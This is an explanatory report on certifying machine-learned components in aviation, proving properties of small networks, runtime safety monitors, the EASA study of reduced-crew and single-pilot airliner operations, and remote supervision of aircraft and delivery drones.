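According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first refuse learned components at levels A and B, so a reduction from B to C might decide whether an airline can use one at all. But the applicant would have to know how many conflicts controllers catch without the detector, and nobody records most of those. The benefit in the example also depends on a controller responding to the warnings, so it would not be evidence for removing the controller.

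The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that the agency's roadmap gives no dates for adopting AI, unlike EASA. In the roadmap, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights are fixed, from "learning" AI, which changes in service, and limits early approvals to learned AI. It also suggests starting with cargo aircraft, drones and other operations where a failure would do less harm.

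Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, has taken one small network through this process. The network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore them, and replaces a slower conventional calculation. Collins gave the FAA the network's design, domain, training data and test results, and the two agreed on how these could satisfy existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present the project as proof that current processes can handle machine learning, but it shows this only for level D, where a failure has minor effects.

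The industry standard is meant to give both regulators a common method. Its first issue will cover aircraft and air traffic control, but not security or human factors. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and gives June 2026 as the publication date, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives the end of December. A separate report on reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027.

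The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft concentrates on how developers work and not enough on the finished network. For the conflict detector, the FAA would want requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when a radar position shifts slightly, and then evidence that the network meets them. This seems right, because developers can follow every step and still produce a bad network. But the measurements are only as good as the data behind them, and judging the data requires looking at the development process.

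The limit at level C excludes most of the AI eventually required for this sequence of automation. A learned detector that helps a controller might fit within the limit. An AI that flies an airliner alone would not, because its failure could be catastrophic, which puts it at level A. Proposed Issue 03 does not remove the limit, because an AI's EASA level and its software level are separate, and an applicant must meet the rules for both.

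### Proving properties of a small network

One way to rely less on data is to prove mathematically that a network never breaks a given rule. The best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X, which tells aircraft to turn left or right. Its table of decisions took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes, but it was unclear whether the networks had kept the table's safe behaviour.

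In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues tried to prove properties of these networks, such as that the network never rates "no turn needed" as the best choice when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A proof covers every possible distance, speed and angle within the stated ranges, while a test can only try some of them.

Each network has 300 units, and each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Fixing which units pass their input on turns the network into a linear formula that a computer can check quickly. But 300 units have 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 2×10⁹⁰. Reluplex leaves most units undecided and splits the problem into cases only when necessary, so it can rule out many patterns at once. It proved many of the properties and found inputs that violated others. Some proofs took more than a day of computing, and some attempts ran out of time.

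Later tools are much faster, but in the worst case each added unit can still double the work. For image-recognition networks, these tools usually prove only that small changes to one picture don't alter the network's answer. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model, which has billions of weights.

Proof is limited by the network's size and by whether someone can write down the property to be proved. For the conflict detector, engineers could try to prove that it always warns about two aircraft at the same level whose straight paths pass within 4 nautical miles of each other. That would rule out some gross errors, but an ordinary program already handles straight paths. Engineers added the network for climbs and turns, where nobody can write a formula for the right answer, so the proof would not cover the cases where the network is most needed.

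A network can also satisfy every property on its list and still cause a collision, because each proof in *Reluplex* covers a single decision and safety depends on the whole sequence. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed what happens when a drone follows a series of the network's commands. Even assuming perfect sensors, an instant response to each command and another aircraft that flies straight, they found paths that ended in a collision.

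Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many verification tools treat a network's numbers as exact, but real computers round them. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found images for which this difference violated a "proved" property. A regulator would therefore need proofs that cover the actual arithmetic of the version in service.

### A simple monitor that takes over

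Engineers can also accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and limit the effects of its errors. A simple conventional program, called a runtime monitor, checks the network's output. If the output would cross a fixed safety limit, the monitor blocks it and switches to a simple backup. US Air Force F-16s use the same idea to protect pilots from their own errors, with a system that pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted.

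The old straight-line projection could serve as the monitor for the conflict detector. The controller would get a warning if either the network or the projection predicted a loss of separation within two minutes. If the network missed a conflict between two aircraft flying straight, the controller would lose the network's earlier warning but still get the projection's later one.

A monitor could also help with the limit at level C. Under ARP4754, the industry guidelines for developing aircraft systems, if a catastrophe can happen only when two independent parts both fail, one part can be at level A and the other at level C. The monitor would be at level A, which is feasible for a short conventional program, and the network would be at level C. The applicant would have to show that the two are independent. EASA is looking at runtime monitors as a way to meet its requirements, but Bezzecchi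 and colleagues stress that EASA does not reduce those requirements merely because a network is part of a larger system.

The network and the monitor may miss the same conflicts, just as separately written versions of a program can fail on the same inputs. A sudden late turn, for example, is hard for both. If each misses one conflict in 1,000, and the monitor misses a tenth of the conflicts that the network misses, the pair misses one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

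### Whether the monitor can detect the danger

The main objection to monitors is that detecting the network's errors may be as hard as doing the network's job. If a simple program could always detect them, engineers might not need the network. The strength of this objection depends on what the monitor has to measure.

A network can plan aircraft routes while a simple program checks its instructions. Checking whether an instruction leaves two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart is much easier than planning the routes of twenty. This arrangement is easier to defend when the danger is a physical quantity that a reliable sensor measures. Traffic control suits it fairly well because radar and transponders already supply the positions.

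The objection is much stronger for perception. Suppose a network searches camera images for other aircraft and misses a glider. A monitor that receives only the network's output, "no traffic", cannot detect the error. It would have to detect the glider itself, probably with another network. A different sensor would help, but a glider without a transponder may also be hard to detect by radar. Some monitors instead check whether an image differs from the training data, but that check is also statistical, and the image with the glider may not look unusual.

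Even when distances are easy to measure, the monitor has to act early enough for the backup to work. Two airliners flying towards each other at a combined 900 knots cover 15 nautical miles a minute. If the backup needs 90 seconds to send an instruction and get one of them to turn, they will close by 22.5 nautical miles in that time. To keep them 5 nautical miles apart, the monitor has to act when they are at least 27.5 nautical miles apart. At that distance, many aircraft that seem to be converging will turn or level off anyway, so a monitor that acts early enough will often interrupt a safe plan.

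If an AI controller issues 5,000 instructions a day and the monitor wrongly blocks one in 10,000, the backup takes over unnecessarily about once every two days. A driverless car can usually slow down and stop when its monitor intervenes, but airliners have to keep flying, so the backup must be able to manage everything in the sector until somebody restores the AI or a controller takes over. The AI therefore cannot safely handle more traffic than the backup can.

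A monitor also enforces only the limits its designers gave it. An AI could keep all aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart while sending one that is short of fuel on a long detour around a storm. A separation monitor would allow every instruction. Its designers could add a fuel limit, but the ground system normally has no data on how much fuel each aircraft has left. Today the controller finds out when the pilot reports it by radio.

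## Flying an airliner with one pilot

In June 2025, EASA published the final results of a study of flights with fewer pilots. The Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, did most of the research. They asked whether eMCO, in which one pilot rests during cruise, can be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls throughout. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate this, but they did not find that eMCO is unsafe, which would need different evidence.

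### How the study worked

In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) first described what two pilots do on a flight today, then worked out what would change if one of them were asleep. They went through 25 scenarios, from a routine radio call to a fire on board, and looked in each for anything in the proposed operation that would replace the second pilot's contribution. They drew on literature reviews, interviews with industry, a survey and two simulator experiments.

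| Source of evidence | Participants | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Online survey, late 2023 | 6,300 pilots with usable answers | Illness, fatigue and grogginess in airline flying |
| A320 simulator, Braunschweig | 5 crews (10 pilots) | Real sleep followed by an engine fire |
| A350 simulator, Munich, September 2024 | Crews on nine test days | Workload and decisions in a medical emergency and a double hydraulic failure |

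Airline pilots are already sometimes alone at the controls. EASA's guidance on "controlled rest" lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. An eMCO segment would last 120 to 150 minutes, and airlines would plan flights around it. The autopilot would have to be working throughout, and the solo pilot would end the segment early if a serious failure or a difficult decision came up.

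Both experiments had limits. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*, wanted ten crews to fly the A320 simulator twice each, but they had trouble recruiting pilots. Five crews flew once each, which was too few for any statistical test. The A350 experiment, described in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), did not involve sleep. A researcher took the "resting" pilot to a briefing room or the coffee bar, then brought them back about two minutes after the solo pilot called. This tested how well a crew works together after a separation. The experiment was designed to find possible hazards, not to estimate how often they would occur.

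### Losing the cross-check

A pilot flying alone has to check their own work, and whatever caused a mistake can also stop them from noticing it. In the A350 simulator, one solo pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected the choice only after the other pilot came back and they went through the options together. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen, but almost all the participants worried about the missing cross-check.

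Software can check some predictable tasks, such as whether the pilot has selected the right altitude, but Zon and Roelen found no general replacement, in technology or procedure, for a second pilot's cross-check. Some errors are irreversible. If one of two engines catches fire and the pilot shuts down the healthy one, the aircraft may lose both. Other problems, such as a false position caused by someone interfering with satellite navigation signals, trigger no warning, so detecting them depends on the pilot's training and alertness.

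The solo pilot can call the other pilot back, but must first recognise the need to. In the A350 experiment, pilots who called early in the medical emergency had a lower workload than those who waited. In the A320 experiment, the solo pilots were reluctant to wake their colleagues, even though they quickly recognised the closure of their destination airport as a reason to end the segment.

### Waking the second pilot

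People think and react more slowly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. Zon and Roelen allow for up to 35 minutes of it. Pilots in the survey who had experienced it said it lasted 17 minutes on average, with answers ranging from a few seconds to two hours. Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon reviewed the existing experiments and found them so varied that applying their results to pilots' performance is "hypothetical".

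In an emergency, crews may not follow a rule that keeps the returning pilot away from the controls for a fixed time. Most of the A350 crews found their 15-minute rule hard to follow, especially when the returning pilot was the captain. If pilots decide for themselves when they are ready, they may take the controls too soon, because people who have just woken up tend to overestimate how well they can perform.

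A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, a person can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds without oxygen. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask within that time. The researchers could not say whether this is feasible. Some aircraft can already descend automatically after losing pressure, but the pilot would still need the mask.

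The A320 experiment had more reassuring results. News that their destination airport had closed interrupted three crews' rest after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed a full segment and faced the same fire about 40 minutes later.

| Average time from the start of the fire | After an interrupted rest (3 crews) | After a full rest (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
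| Fire button pushed | 1.0 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The only large difference is in the last row, where one crew took 11 minutes, and that step is not urgent. But in one of the three interrupted crews, the pilot who had been resting did not feel fit to act, so the other did both jobs and checked his own actions. By the time the fire started, the resting pilots had also been awake for about four minutes and were already in the cockpit.

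Three crews are also too few to rule out a serious problem. If one crew in five failed to handle such a fire, there would still be a 51% chance that all three succeeded.

### Fatigue and toilet breaks

The solo pilots in the A320 experiment had a low or comfortable workload, but four out of five reported high fatigue, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They had arrived at 3 a.m. after less than four hours' sleep on average, and they could not have coffee or snacks to stay alert. Real crews could have both, but they would also fly through the night.

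The pilots whose rest was not interrupted slept for 99 minutes on average, so eMCO might leave a crew fresher for the landing. The evidence was mixed, as one pilot was clearly less tired than his colleague afterwards and the other was just as tired. EASA says existing research cannot show what balance of rest and flying would work best with a reduced crew.

A more basic problem is that the solo pilot has to stay strapped in. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, and a solo segment can last two and a half hours. A pilot who urgently needs the toilet may not be able to wait for the other to recover from sleep inertia. Zon and Roelen would then count the first pilot as incapacitated while the second is still groggy.

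Shorter segments would help, but pilots would also benefit less from resting. The pilots in the experiment took about 14 minutes to fall asleep and, on a full segment, had to be awake 20 minutes before it ended. With the same timings, a 90-minute segment would allow less than an hour of sleep.

### If the solo pilot collapses

With two pilots, each can see if the other falls ill. In a simulator study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen (1971), pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with a range of 30 seconds to 4 minutes. Zon and Roelen want any replacement for this monitoring to detect incapacitation about as quickly. If cabin crew visited the cockpit every 15 minutes, a collapse would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

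*Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Roelen, Simons et al., 2024) found no single instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation. Boeing has a system that alerts the crew if nobody has touched certain controls for a set time, but a healthy pilot may have little to do for long periods in cruise. Tests of a similar Airbus system on 28 flights found that it might also need eye tracking, which sunglasses and changing light can disrupt. Trains have switches that the driver must keep operating, but an unconscious driver's weight can keep a pedal pressed, as happened in an Australian rail accident in 2003. EU data protection law may also limit medical monitoring.

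Making a monitor more sensitive usually produces more false alarms. If a monitor gave one false alarm per 1,000 solo hours and pilots suddenly collapsed once per million solo hours, it would wake the resting pilot unnecessarily 1,000 times for every real collapse.

The required reliability depends on how often pilots collapse. Zon and Roelen put the probability for older pilots on the order of 10⁻⁶ per hour, though they omit the unit, which is given in the underlying table in Roelen and colleagues. The figure is the upper estimate for sudden and complete incapacitation at ages 55 to 64, calculated from hospital admissions for heart and circulatory disease and adjusted for pilots' better health.

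If the aircraft were lost every time the system failed to handle a pilot's collapse, the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures would apply. At 10⁻⁶ collapses per hour, detection and recovery together could then fail in at most one collapse out of 1,000. Other estimates of the collapse rate give very different maximum failure rates.

| Source of the rate | Incapacitations per hour | Failures allowed under the 10⁻⁹ limit |
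|---|---|---|
| Ages 55–64, from deaths | 6×10⁻⁸ | 1 in 60 |
| US airline pilots, 1993–1998 | 4.5×10⁻⁷ | 1 in 450 |
| Ages 55–64, from hospital admissions | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pilot survey | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 100,000 |

The US figure comes from DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher (2004). Roelen and colleagues quote it once as 0.45 per million flight hours, as in the table, and once as 0.45 per 10 million, which would allow one failure in 45. The survey figure is how often pilots reported taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague. It is probably too high for sudden illness, because pilots were recalling whole careers, many counted fatigue as incapacitation, and one respondent's answers implied more than 13 takeovers per year of flying. But a monitor also has to detect a pilot who has fallen asleep, since that pilot can't respond to an emergency either.

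Medical standards for pilots also rely on the second pilot. ICAO's "1% rule" allows a pilot a 1% risk per year of becoming incapacitated, or about 10⁻⁶ per hour, and assumes that on a two-pilot flight only one case in 1,000 leads to a fatal accident. That figure follows from two assumptions: only about a tenth of the flight is critical, and the other pilot fails to take over in one critical case out of 100. The second assumption does not hold when the other pilot is asleep, so Roelen and colleagues want a new method of medical assessment before eMCO begins. Under current EU rules, pilots aged 60 or over could not fly eMCO segments.

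### Whether an undetected collapse is a catastrophe

The one-in-1,000 limit may be too strict, because an aircraft in cruise can keep flying for some time with nobody at the controls. When a Lufthansa pilot became incapacitated while alone in the cockpit, the aircraft flew on autopilot for about 10 minutes (Dubois, *Incapacitated Lufthansa Pilot Alone In The Cockpit, Report Says*). Roelen and colleagues classify a failure to detect incapacitation during eMCO as major, not catastrophic, which allows it to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. If pilots are incapacitated once in a million hours, an aircraft would meet that limit even without a detection system.

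The pilots' union ALPA says in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) that a sudden loss of consciousness in the solo pilot "might be a catastrophic failure condition", because that pilot might not be able to wake the resting pilot in time. The right classification depends on what else goes wrong before the resting pilot returns.

Suppose that nobody notices the solo pilot's collapse, that the resting pilot returns 75 minutes later on average, and that an emergency requiring immediate action occurs once in 10,000 hours. With 10⁻⁶ collapses per hour, an emergency would occur while the pilot was incapacitated about once in 8 billion solo hours, which is within the catastrophic limit. At the survey's rate, this would happen once in 80 million solo hours, about 12 times the limit, so the system would have to catch at least 92% of collapses.

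This calculation treats the collapse and the emergency as independent, but they can have the same cause. Smoke or a loss of cabin pressure can incapacitate the pilot and endanger the aircraft at the same time. An unconscious pilot might also fall against the controls. A convincing safety case would therefore need both a good detector and automation that can handle these emergencies by itself.

### Not demonstrated is not the same as unsafe

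A regulator can refuse a proposal without proving it dangerous, because the proposer has to show that it is safe enough. Zon and Roelen could not estimate the effectiveness of systems meant to detect incapacitation or support handovers between pilots, because manufacturers did not share the details. A manufacturer might have an excellent monitor that the study could not take into account. EASA limited its conclusion to current cockpit designs.

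The loss of cross-checking is a stronger argument against eMCO than sleep inertia is. Cross-checking is a known safeguard and the researchers found no full replacement for it, so some loss of safety is likely unless eMCO improves safety elsewhere. The experiment was too small to show whether sleep inertia has a serious effect or none. The similar response times in the engine fire are therefore only weak evidence for eMCO, and the one wrong choice of diversion airport is equally weak evidence against it.

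The study compared eMCO with flights on which both pilots stay on duty. But manufacturers mainly want eMCO for long-haul flights, many of which now carry extra pilots so that two can always be at the controls. On those flights, eMCO would also remove the relief pilots, and the crew might get less rest instead of more.

### One pilot for the whole flight

Single-pilot operations (SiPO) are much harder to justify because there is no second pilot on board to wake. If the pilot collapses just before landing, a 90-second delay is too long. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck's *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (2025) concludes that detection would have to be almost instantaneous. The aircraft would then have to abandon or complete the take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land by itself.

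An aircraft that can do all this hardly needs a pilot for normal flying. The pilot would mainly be there to make unforeseen decisions, after hours of monitoring with little to do. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck note that researchers know little about how boredom followed by a sudden rise in workload affects such decisions. The automation's reliability would matter most in an emergency, when the pilot would also be most useful.

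A flight attendant or another employee could also train to land the aircraft as a backup, but that person would have to be on every flight and keep their skills up. A pilot on the ground could help or take over if the data link were reliable and secure. Flying today's airliners with one pilot, without other changes, would not be as safe as flying them with two.

Smaller aircraft already fly with one pilot. In the EU, some propeller aircraft with no more than nine passenger seats can fly commercially this way. EASA has certified some light jets for one pilot, including the Cessna Citation 525 and the HondaJet. To fly with one pilot, these jets must have specified equipment, such as a working autopilot on the HondaJet. Some small aircraft have a Garmin system that can divert and land them if the pilot stops responding.

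The accident record is less encouraging. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US figures showing that, from 1980 to 1989, pilots became incapacitated 32 times on charter and other on-demand flights, leading to 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time.

These figures support having a second pilot but do not measure the benefit precisely. They don't include flight hours, so nobody can calculate hourly rates from them. The second pilot succeeded in all 51 cases, which rules out only failure rates above about 6%. That is too few cases to show that a second pilot fails less than once in 1,000.

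The record of small aircraft cannot show that a single-pilot airliner would be safe either. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because these aircraft carry fewer people. Airliners are also more complex to operate, and an accident could kill ten to a hundred times as many passengers.

Regulators can also withdraw permission to fly with one pilot, as the FAA did in September 2026 when it ended exemptions for some Cessna Citations. An exemption sets aside a rule that would otherwise apply, so it differs from certifying an aircraft for one pilot, as EASA did with the Citation 525. The withdrawal is weak evidence about airliners with new cockpits, but it is a reason not to treat every single-pilot jet flight as a settled precedent.

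### The dispute over crew size

Manufacturers point to the automation already in cockpits and argue that new systems and procedures can make up for the resting pilot's absence. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus listed its aims for eMCO, including detecting drowsiness and incapacitation, reducing workload, helping the pilot deal with failures and allowing a safe toilet break. Some of the technology exists, such as Airbus autopilots that can carry out an emergency descent or a collision-avoidance manoeuvre by themselves.

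These functions address emergencies that engineers can define in advance, but they do much less to replace a colleague who questions a bad decision. Airbus's aims are sensible, but without details of how it will achieve them, they are not evidence that it can.

ALPA argues that eMCO must not begin until crew monitoring is reliable and automation can keep the flight safe until the resting pilot takes over. Pilots in the survey also worried that one person could not cope with take-off, landing or an emergency. Neither side is neutral, since pilots' unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft. But the union's demand for proof matches the standard EASA already applies, and the study supports the union's concerns about monitoring and cross-checking, though not the stronger claim that no technology could ever replace the second pilot.

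The savings are also uncertain. Zon and Roelen expect little economic benefit unless regulators let crews work longer hours, and found no sign of plans to do so. The new systems, procedures and training would cost money. If airlines later asked for longer hours to make eMCO worthwhile, regulators would need new evidence on fatigue, because the study assumed today's limits would stay.

The dispute affected the research project. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and the pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA among the groups consulted. The subject was so sensitive that, after discussions with EASA, the project avoided social media and public conferences and dropped its plan to involve the wider research community. As a result, fewer outside specialists could challenge the methods during the project, though this does not make the findings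 wrong.

### Testing a "smart cockpit" with two pilots

EASA set up rulemaking task RMT.0739 to write rules for eMCO but has put off its decision until 2030. EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" and prove its safety benefit on normal two-pilot flights first. The cockpit would reduce workload, monitor the crew's performance and alertness, and detect incapacitation. It would also need protection against security threats, which matter more when one person is alone in the cockpit for hours.

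This order is sensible because both pilots remain available if the technology fails. It should also produce useful data on drowsiness fairly quickly, since drowsiness is common and one pilot can often confirm whether the monitor is right about the other.

Sudden collapses are too rare to test a monitor on real cases alone. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 real cases without a miss. At a rate of 10⁻⁶ per pilot per hour, the world's airlines have about 156 cases a year, so collecting enough would take 19 years even if every airliner had the monitor. Manufacturers will therefore have to rely partly on simulated collapses, and show that the monitor responds to actors as it would to people who are really ill.

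Two-pilot flights also cannot show whether a sleeping pilot can take over in time. Simulator trials could show this if they used many more crews than the five in Braunschweig, let the second pilot really sleep, and started emergencies while that pilot was still in bed.

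## Supervising aircraft from the ground, and flying with no pilot

If an airliner's only pilot collapses, the aircraft is supervised remotely until it lands. *Toward single pilot operations*, by Martins, Lieb and colleagues, describes SAFELAND, a European plan for this situation. Under the plan, each aircraft has its own ground operator during departure and arrival, while one operator watches several aircraft in cruise.

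If a pilot collapses in cruise, the aircraft disables its cockpit controls, follows its last clearance on autopilot and alerts the cruise operator. The operator calls the pilot in case it is a false alarm, then takes command, declares an emergency and hands the aircraft to a stand-by operator who is watching no other aircraft. The stand-by operator chooses an airport from a list suggested by the automation, gets a route from air traffic control and sends it to the autopilot. The aircraft then lands itself. If a flight started with nobody on board who could fly, the ground operators would need the same equipment and skills for the whole journey.

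### What the supervisor has to work with

In this plan, the supervisor on the ground sends the aircraft a heading, altitude, speed or route rather than moving its controls directly, and the automation can reject a command that exceeds what the aircraft can do. One reason for this is delay. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite travels about 72,000 kilometres between the ground and the aircraft, which takes a quarter of a second, and the reply takes as long again. This half-second round trip hardly matters for an instruction to descend to 10,000 feet, but an airliner about to touch down at 140 knots covers 36 metres in that time, so somebody steering it by hand from the ground would always be correcting an error that had already changed.

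The supervisor also needs to know the position and condition of each aircraft. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline, a drone delivery company, requires the ground station to show altitude, position, direction, speed, battery condition, distance, and the quality of the link and of satellite navigation. The station must also sound or display an alert if a drone loses its link, leaves its permitted area or comes near an intruder. This is enough for a small electric drone with few systems. A supervisor of airliners would also need information on each aircraft's engines, hydraulics, cabin pressure, fuel and ice.

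Somebody supervising several aircraft also needs time to understand a problem with one of them, but the evidence on this is fairly encouraging. In a NASA experiment with 35 airline pilots, some ground operators learned about a flight's situation before it needed their help and others did not. Johnson's *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft* reports no evidence that lacking this knowledge affected their workload or understanding once they began to help, provided that the displays were good. However, these operators were supporting a pilot on board who could keep the aircraft under control and explain what was wrong, while the supervisor of an aircraft with no pilot would have only the displays.

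### When the link drops

A lost link would go roughly as follows.

1. The aircraft and the ground station stop receiving each other's messages. Each waits for a set time before it treats the link as lost. If the wait is too short, brief dropouts will trigger emergency procedures for nothing. If it is too long, the aircraft flies on with nobody aware that it is alone.
2. The ground station alerts the supervisor, and the aircraft changes its transponder code to warn air traffic control. The supervisor telephones the controller, because a remote pilot's radio calls often go through the aircraft and fail along with the link.
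3. The aircraft tries to restore contact, for example through a second radio. Zipline's drones must fly a predetermined route to get the link back.
4. If that fails, the aircraft follows a plan loaded earlier, such as holding for ten minutes and then flying to a particular airport. The controller has to know this plan, since the aircraft can't accept new instructions and everyone else has to keep out of its way.
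5. The aircraft avoids other traffic and lands by itself.
6. If the link comes back first, the supervisor has to check that the displayed position and settings are current before sending anything. The system also has to discard old commands, or a turn that made sense five minutes ago could take effect now.

The fourth step is the hardest to get right because conditions change after somebody loads the plan. If a thunderstorm is now over the chosen airport, the aircraft would need to find that out and choose another airport without help.

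Suppose an aircraft loses its link for ten minutes once in 1,000 flight hours, and a problem that needs a person's judgement comes up once in 10,000 hours. If the two are independent, they coincide about once in 60 million hours. That is 17 times the limit for catastrophic failures, so the automation would have to handle at least 94% of these problems alone. The true rate could be higher, since a lightning strike or an electrical failure might both knock out the antenna and cause a problem that the supervisor would have needed to solve.

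SAFELAND assumes a reliable link with no gaps in coverage. That is reasonable in a study of how people should share the work, but it means the study provides no evidence about lost links.

### How many aircraft one person can watch

Remote supervision saves little money unless one person can watch several aircraft, which depends on how often each aircraft needs attention. Airline crews deal with a malfunction on about 20% of flights. If each malfunction took a supervisor six minutes and flights lasted two hours, an aircraft would need attention 1% of the time.

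If ten such aircraft have problems independently, the chance that none needs attention at a given moment is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, and the chance that exactly one does is 9.1%. Two or more need attention at once the remaining 0.43% of the time, or about 37 hours a year for a desk staffed day and night. The table shows how this changes with the number of aircraft and the reliability of each.

| Aircraft per supervisor | Two or more need attention, at 1% each | At 0.1% each |
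|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% of the time | 0.0003% |
| 10 | 0.43% | 0.0045% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 8.9% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 26% | 0.46% |

A supervisor with 100 aircraft that rarely need help is therefore about as likely to face two problems at once as a supervisor with ten ordinary aircraft. So the ratio of aircraft to supervisors means little without knowing how often the aircraft need help.

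The table also assumes that problems are independent, but a storm can affect several aircraft at once. Suppose the ten aircraft fly in the same region, and half of the 1% of the time that each needs attention is due to storms or link outages that affect all ten together. Two or more then need attention 0.61% of the time, up from 0.43%, and for most of that time all ten need it. That amounts to 44 hours a year with all ten needing attention at once, whereas if problems were independent, five or more would need it at once for less than one second a year.

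If the supervisor spends six minutes on each of ten aircraft in turn, the last one waits 54 minutes. Airlines plan for jets to land with about 30 minutes of fuel in reserve, so some could run out of fuel before the supervisor gets to them.

An airline could spread each supervisor's aircraft across different regions, so that no single storm affects them all. But the supervisor would then have to follow the weather, airports and controllers of ten regions instead of one, and would probably take longer to understand each problem.

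SAFELAND's stand-by operators are better suited to isolated emergencies than to failures that affect many aircraft at once. Martins and colleagues cite an Australian rate of 29 pilot incapacitations per million departures, which might halve with one pilot on board instead of two. Suppose 1,000 single-pilot airliners are in the air at all times, on two-hour flights, and each incapacitation occupies a stand-by operator for 90 minutes. Two incapacitations would overlap for only about half an hour a year, so a very small pool of operators could cover a very large fleet. If a satellite failure cut off all 1,000 aircraft, no affordable pool could cover them, and extra staff could not help while the link was down, so the aircraft would have to manage without stand-by operators.

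### Experiments with people

NASA first designed its traffic displays and alerts for remote pilots who fly one aircraft each. To test whether they would also work for pilots flying several, its researchers had sixteen drone pilots fly three simulated scenarios. Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018) note in *Multi-UAS HITL*, their slides on the results, that adding aircraft has often made operators perform worse, and that the number a person can handle depends largely on the automation and on their other tasks.

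A study of sixteen pilots can show that a display is confusing, but it is too small to show that serious mistakes are rare. Even if all 48 runs had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could have been as high as 6%.

Pilots' own estimates are even less certain. Some pilots talked NASA researchers through plausible emergencies, and their estimates of how many aircraft they could normally manage averaged 12.8 but ranged from 5 to 20. They mostly wanted a high level of automation with the option to take control. In one NASA concept for airliners, a ground dispatcher monitored 30 aircraft, but each still had a pilot on board.

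Aerospace America reports that researchers at NASA's Langley centre flew five real drones at once, but each human supervisor watched only one. They tested supervisors with several aircraft only in simulation. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing a pilotless air taxi, has also worked with NASA on a simulation in which one supervisor oversaw three autonomous aircraft flying instrument routes around San Francisco Bay among conventional traffic. According to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, the team measured how quickly supervisors answered communications, how long tasks were delayed, and how well supervisors kept track of events. These measures are useful for airliners too, because the supervisors had to deal with ordinary air traffic control.

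Communication may well limit the ratio of aircraft to supervisors more than monitoring does. Saephan and Sadler (2025) describe arrangements in which a team shares a fleet and its members keep switching between aircraft and tasks. Workload generally rises with the number of aircraft, but a NASA working group has suggested that the real cause is the number of exceptions, or events that depart from the plan. DroneLife (2026) reports that research from the group's July 2025 meeting found that communication requirements mattered more than the number of drones. Both explanations could be right, since most exceptions require people to communicate.

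Airliners talk to controllers throughout a flight, often on different frequencies, while delivery drones rarely need to. If one person supervised ten airliners and each needed three minutes of radio time an hour, two or more would need the supervisor at once 8.6% of the time, even in normal operation. Controllers could instead send routine instructions as data, which the aircraft could accept automatically. But automatic acceptance would remove the person who now questions odd instructions.

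### What delivery drones have shown

Drone companies already assign more aircraft to each pilot than these experiments did. At Flytrex, which delivers food around Dallas, one pilot watches up to ten drones at the busiest times, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. The pilot doesn't steer them, but once brought one back when the wind picked up seconds after take-off. Weather is the most common hazard there and can easily affect all ten drones at once.

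One pilot at Wing, Alphabet's drone company, can oversee up to 50 drones in Australia, triple the earlier limit, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Wing approved to expand drone deliveries in Melbourne*. Wing says its drones plan routes, check their condition and respond to problems on their own, so an individual flight needs no human involvement. If each drone therefore needed attention only 0.1% of the time, a pilot overseeing 50 would face two problems at once less often than a pilot overseeing ten aircraft that each needed attention 1% of the time.

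| Operation | Drones per pilot | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Flytrex, Dallas | Up to 10 | Deliveries within three miles |
| Zipline, FAA waiver to July 2027 | Up to 10 | Restricted areas, ground observers, no paid deliveries |
| Wing, FAA waiver from May to August 2025 | Up to 50 | Restricted areas, at most 200 feet up, or 400 with notice |
| Wing, Australia | Up to 50 | Commercial deliveries |
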